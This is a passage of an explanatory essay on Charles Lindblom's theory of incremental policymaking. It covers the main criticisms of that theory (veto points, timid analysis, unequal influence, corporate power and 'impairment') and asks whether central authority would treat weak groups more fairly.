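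As Social Science Works points out, a preference for marginal changes implies nothing about their pace or direction. The American Social Security system shows that small changes can add up quickly for a country but still reach some people late. The 1935 law provided old-age pensions for workers in commerce and industry. Congress brought in many farm and domestic workers in the 1950s, added disability benefits in 1956, and created health insurance for older people in 1965. Most of these steps were modest, but together they made a very different system. However, the workers left out in 1935 included most Black workers, who had to wait fifteen years or more. Historians disagree about whether Congress excluded these workers to satisfy southern employers or because the taxes would have been hard to collect.

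Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox defended small steps in *Gradual* (2023). According to a review in Australian Book Review, they present incrementalism as the only way to handle an issue as contentious as immigration, since no single position can command a majority. They contrast this with President Johnson's Great Society, in which some programmes for poor children stalled because the government introduced big changes too quickly to build support or test its assumptions. Their immigration example supports Lindblom's claim that small steps can be adopted where large ones can't. Their account of the Great Society shows that large reforms can fail, which gives even people who badly want change a reason for caution.

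### Who can say no

Lindblom blamed the slowness of American politics on veto powers. A committee chairman, either house of Congress, the President or a court can stop a proposal, and he thought corporations had similar powers. Since vetoes can block small changes as well as large ones, he expected little from bolder proposals and more from having fewer vetoes. According to Atkinson, *Politics and Markets* (1977) had already described the spread of veto points as the "pivotal" threat to existing democracies.

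If five bodies had to approve the yearly pension rise, and each independently did so nine times in ten, the rise would go through in only 59 per cent of years. Over eight years, the pension would grow by about 15 per cent on average, instead of 27 per cent.

Atkinson argues that Lindblom complained about vetoes without building them into his theory. Atkinson recommends the work of the political scientist George Tsebelis, who starts from the policy in force and asks which changes every veto player would accept. Suppose three parties must all agree to any change in the pension. They want it to be £180, £230 and £260 a week, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. If the pension is now £200, the first party will refuse any rise and the other two will refuse any cut, so even a 1 per cent rise is impossible.

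If the pension were £150, all three parties would want to raise it. The first would accept anything up to £210, so the pension could go up by 40 per cent in one step. Policy here stands still for years and then jumps, which is quite unlike Lindblom's picture. The example also suggests that small steps would not get past a determined opponent. Lindblom's argument holds up better if a party loses something by using its veto, since it may not think a £2 rise worth a fight. Atkinson notes that parties sometimes accept a short-term loss to keep a coalition together, which would also let small steps through. But an opponent who expects the steps to add up has good reason to fight the first one.

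Atkinson's other explanation is psychological. Lindblom assumed that decision-makers start from the status quo and then change it, but experiments suggest that people are reluctant to change it at all. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they blame themselves more for harm they cause than for harm they allow. In one of Atkinson's examples, many parents refuse a vaccine that would kill fewer than 5 children in 10,000, although the disease kills 10 in 10,000. Accountability can increase this reluctance. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their decisions resisted approving a drug that might kill some patients, even when its benefits outweighed its risks. A minister who will be held accountable for a failed change, but not for the harm done by leaving things alone, is in a similar position.

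These findings count against Lindblom's optimism that officials will keep adjusting policy, but much less against small steps, since a nervous minister has less to lose from them. Atkinson himself thinks trial and error is probably the best way to persuade reluctant decision-makers to try something new.

The strategy's speed conflicts with another of its advantages, which is that mistakes are easy to undo. Leslie Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* takes up Lindblom's example of a traffic engineer who relieves congestion by making a few streets one-way. Once the streets change, the people who benefit from the new system will defend it. Small steps can accumulate into a large reform if they are hard to reverse, but mistakes can accumulate too. If the steps are easy to reverse, the next government can gradually undo eight years of pension rises.

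### Timid thinking

Lindblom conceded in 1979 that incremental analysis can encourage timid thinking. An analyst who spends her career comparing a 26-week benefit with a 28-week one may stop wondering whether the country needs a different kind of insurance. He wanted analysts to supplement their small comparisons with broad, speculative and sometimes utopian thinking about where policy might go. This would give them more options and help them notice whether their small steps were leading in a direction they wanted.

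A ministry's habits could easily stop this remedy from working. Dror warned in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking* that an improvement in policymaking may have no effect if it falls below a critical threshold, because the rest of the system neutralises it. For example, officials can turn a new planning method into an empty ritual. One imaginative analyst in a cautious department may have as little effect. Dror proposed eleven reforms, including explicit decisions about strategy and more encouragement of invention.

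### Unequal partisans

Amitai Etzioni made the second charge in his 1967 article on mixed scanning. He argued that decisions partisans reach by adjusting to one another will reflect the interests of the most powerful and neglect people who are poor or unorganised.

Lindblom had tried to answer this charge in 1961, before Etzioni made it. He thought that mutual adjustment often weighs conflicting interests satisfactorily. People have no agreed formula for weighing them, so a central coordinator's weights would be partly arbitrary too. He also expected policy to respond most to widely or intensely held values, because groups with similar interests form alliances. He didn't think everyone had to take part, because a small minority could produce a satisfactory result if its members' views roughly matched those of everyone who cared about the issue.

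That last condition matters. Suppose 60,000 people in a city want better buses and 40,000 want cheaper parking. If 1 per cent of each group writes to the council or attends its meetings, the council hears from 600 people who want buses and 400 who want parking. But if the people who want parking are better off and have more free time, and 3 per cent of them take part, the council hears from 1,200 of them, and the minority looks twice as large as the majority. Political scientists have repeatedly found that richer and better-educated people are more active in politics, so the second case is more realistic.

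Networks can reduce the disadvantage of small groups. *Assessing incrementalism* criticises Lindblom for treating partisans as separate bodies that bump into one another, and gives the example of the Climate Action Network, which then had about 450 member organisations worldwide. A small environmental group can use research that another member paid for. But companies can also share the cost of analysis, through trade associations, so this helps both sides.

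Lindblom also argued in 1961 that a democracy survives only if its main groups agree to keep following its rules, and that each can demand concessions in return for agreeing. He concluded that gross differences in influence are not necessarily irrational, because some groups may have to accept them to get the consent of others. He admitted that demanding concessions could turn into blackmail, "as perhaps it has been in the fight against desegregation".

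The example weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. If northern politicians tolerated segregation to keep white southerners committed to the system, the burden fell on Black southerners, most of whom could not vote and whose consent nobody was seeking. Burdening one group to win another's agreement is much easier to defend when the burdened group takes part in the bargain.

In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American national policy between 1981 and 2002 with surveys of what people at different income levels wanted. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five well-off Americans supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page had taken account of the views of the well-off and of organised interest groups, the views of people on average incomes made almost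 no difference.

Their critics point out that the rich and the middle class wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of these questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class. The study is therefore better evidence that policy rarely follows average citizens when everyone else disagrees with them than that the rich always win. It also bears on the first charge, because even changes that most well-off people wanted failed more than half the time.

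### Ordinary issues and grand ones

In 1961 Lindblom suggested that the distribution of income might be best left as a by-product of narrower decisions, with nobody choosing it deliberately. By the late 1970s it was one of his main examples of what mutual adjustment doesn't deal with. He now distinguished ordinary issues, such as the route of a road, from a few grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and the privileges of corporations. Many partisans contest the ordinary issues, but he thought there was very little contest over the grand ones.

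Lindblom also changed his explanation of why debate was so narrow. In the 1963 book, he and Braybrooke had attributed much of the agreement among analysts to the fact that they "share a common culture". *Assessing incrementalism* argues that this is strange, given the conflicts over race and war that divided the United States in the same decade. By 1979, Lindblom thought that power as well as agreement kept subjects such as income distribution off the agenda.

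*Politics and Markets* explained why business holds a special position among powerful groups. A government's popularity depends on jobs and growth, but private companies decide where to invest, what technology to use and how many people to employ. Governments can forbid a company to do something, but they usually can't order it to build a factory. Companies also have more money, staff and contacts than other interest groups, but Lindblom thought those advantages mattered less.

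Suppose a region is considering a pollution rule that would prevent £8 million worth of illness a year. The rule would affect a chemical plant with 4,000 workers, and if the plant closed, the public would lose £40 million a year in taxes and benefits. If officials see a one-in-four chance of closure, the expected loss of £10 million outweighs the gain, and the company avoids the rule without lobbying. The officials aren't corrupt, and they are right to care about the workers. But their decision depends on an estimate that the company can influence and has reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of closure were one in ten, the expected loss would be only £4 million, and the rule would be worth having. An independent study of the plant's finances could therefore reduce the company's advantage, though not remove it.

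An obvious objection to Lindblom's theory is that business often loses. In 1970, Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act and a workplace safety law, and industry disliked much of both. Lindblom could reasonably reply that these were ordinary issues. But if any issue that business loses can then be called ordinary, no counter-example can refute the theory. To test it, researchers would need to list the grand issues in advance.

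One case that belongs on such a list is a plan that Sweden's main trade union confederation adopted in 1976. Large companies would have had to issue new shares each year to funds controlled by the unions, and over time the funds could have taken over much of Swedish industry. Swedes argued about the plan for years, so a grand issue can reach the agenda. Business leaders campaigned hard against it, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished the funds. The outcome fits Lindblom's view of corporate power better than his view that people don't discuss such questions, but most voters may simply have disliked the plan.

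### Impaired thinking

Lindblom's explanation became more pessimistic in *Inquiry and Change* (1990). He argued that society damages people's ability to think about public problems, an effect he called impairment. The causes included social inequality, indoctrination, concentrated media ownership and government control of information. According to Atkinson, Lindblom thought the range of options under discussion was even narrower than incremental analysis would lead one to expect. He compared the progress of understanding to a train that stops at every station but "arrives at each stop late".

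In a 2000 interview republished by Social Science Works, Lindblom explained impairment through the history of elites. He argued that violence is an inefficient way to stay in power, so elites teach people to respect hierarchy, trust their leaders and fear equality. He did not think this required a conspiracy, because members of the elite hear the same messages and eventually believe them too.

If he was right, the strategy has a serious problem, because impairment could give a whole society a shared blind spot that adding more analysts would do little to correct.

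However, the theory is hard to test. If impairment affects everyone, it presumably affects the social scientists who write about it. The theory also makes it tempting to dismiss people who disagree. A voter who accepts inequality may have absorbed her employer's opinions, or she may have considered the matter and concluded that higher taxes would leave her worse off. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen citizens time, a variety of expert advice and a chance to argue, then seeing whether they begin to consider options they had never discussed. If they did, Lindblom's claim that their earlier thinking was limited would look stronger, though the advisers would bring their own assumptions.

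Lindblom had some hope. He observed in the interview that most shoppers never check the price of lettuce, but that the 5 per cent or so who do are enough to keep prices down. He thought a similarly small group of active citizens might be enough to improve a democracy. The comparison is weak because a shop charges everyone the same price, so careful shoppers protect careless ones too, whereas active citizens can often win things for themselves alone, as when the residents of one street persuade a council to send lorries down the next street instead.

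### What survives from 1963

Lindblom denied in 1979 that his view of business contradicted his earlier theory, and he was largely right about the parts of that theory that concern a single analyst. Nobody can completely analyse a large problem, as he claimed, and impairment is another reason why. Analysts can still sensibly compare small differences, look for specific ills and return to a problem, at least on ordinary issues.

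Lindblom's later work does more to weaken the claim that many separate analysts make up for one another's omissions. They may do so on ordinary issues for interests that are organised, but he no longer expected it on grand issues. His later work most weakens the assumption that narrow debate reflects shared values, because he came to explain the narrowness by power and impairment instead. An official whose pension proposal would shift money from poor people to rich people should therefore examine that effect herself.

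### Would a central authority be fairer?

Etzioni's charge would be a reason to prefer central decision-making only if a central authority treated weak groups better. Lindblom replied in 1979 that it may not. A central authority can protect existing inequalities as effectively as any process of mutual adjustment, and many have done so. Whoever controls a central authority also has fewer people to bargain with.

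Health care in the late 1940s shows how central power can help people with little influence. Doctors' associations in Britain and the United States both fought government plans for medical care. The British government had a large majority in a system with few vetoes, and it opened the National Health Service in 1948 after making concessions to the doctors. President Truman's plan for national health insurance failed in Congress. Four decades later, Britain's central power hurt people with little influence. Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax with the poll tax, a charge on each adult that took a much larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. After mass refusals to pay and a riot in London, a new government replaced it in 1993. Because its system had few vetoes, Britain could adopt both policies quickly and also abolish the second one quickly.

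Comparing two countries can't settle the question, because they differ in so many other ways. Better evidence would come from comparing many countries with similar economies but different numbers of veto points, to see whether poor and unorganised people do better where power is more concentrated. Researchers would also need to study what happens when a country changes its political system.

In a 1998 study of rich democracies, Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz separated two sorts of veto. Parties in a coalition government share responsibility and have to reach agreement, and countries with more vetoes of this sort tended to have less income inequality. Inequality tended to be higher where separate institutions, such as a president and two houses of a legislature, could block one another. The sample was small, and countries that already cared about equality may have chosen different constitutions.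 But the results suggest that the number of participants matters less than whether they have to solve problems together or can refuse.

Governments can also make mutual adjustment fairer without replacing it. As Social Science Works describes his theory, Lindblom thought that politicians should regulate this bargaining much as they regulate markets. If talks about the future of livestock farming neglect animals and the environment, the government should strengthen the groups that speak for them, which it could do by funding their research or giving them a seat in the talks. This approach depends on a central judgement about which interests are too weak, and a government worried about farm jobs may be reluctant to make it.

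In the 2000 interview Lindblom went further and proposed barring companies from making political contributions, spreading political opinions or funding research. He said he had become "more inclined to the left", but he still wanted small, testable reforms. He thought the American constitution had enormous shortcomings but feared that a convention to write a new one would be a catastrophe because of who would attend. In 2010 his proposal on company money met the kind of veto he had complained about, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government may not prohibit independent political spending by corporations.
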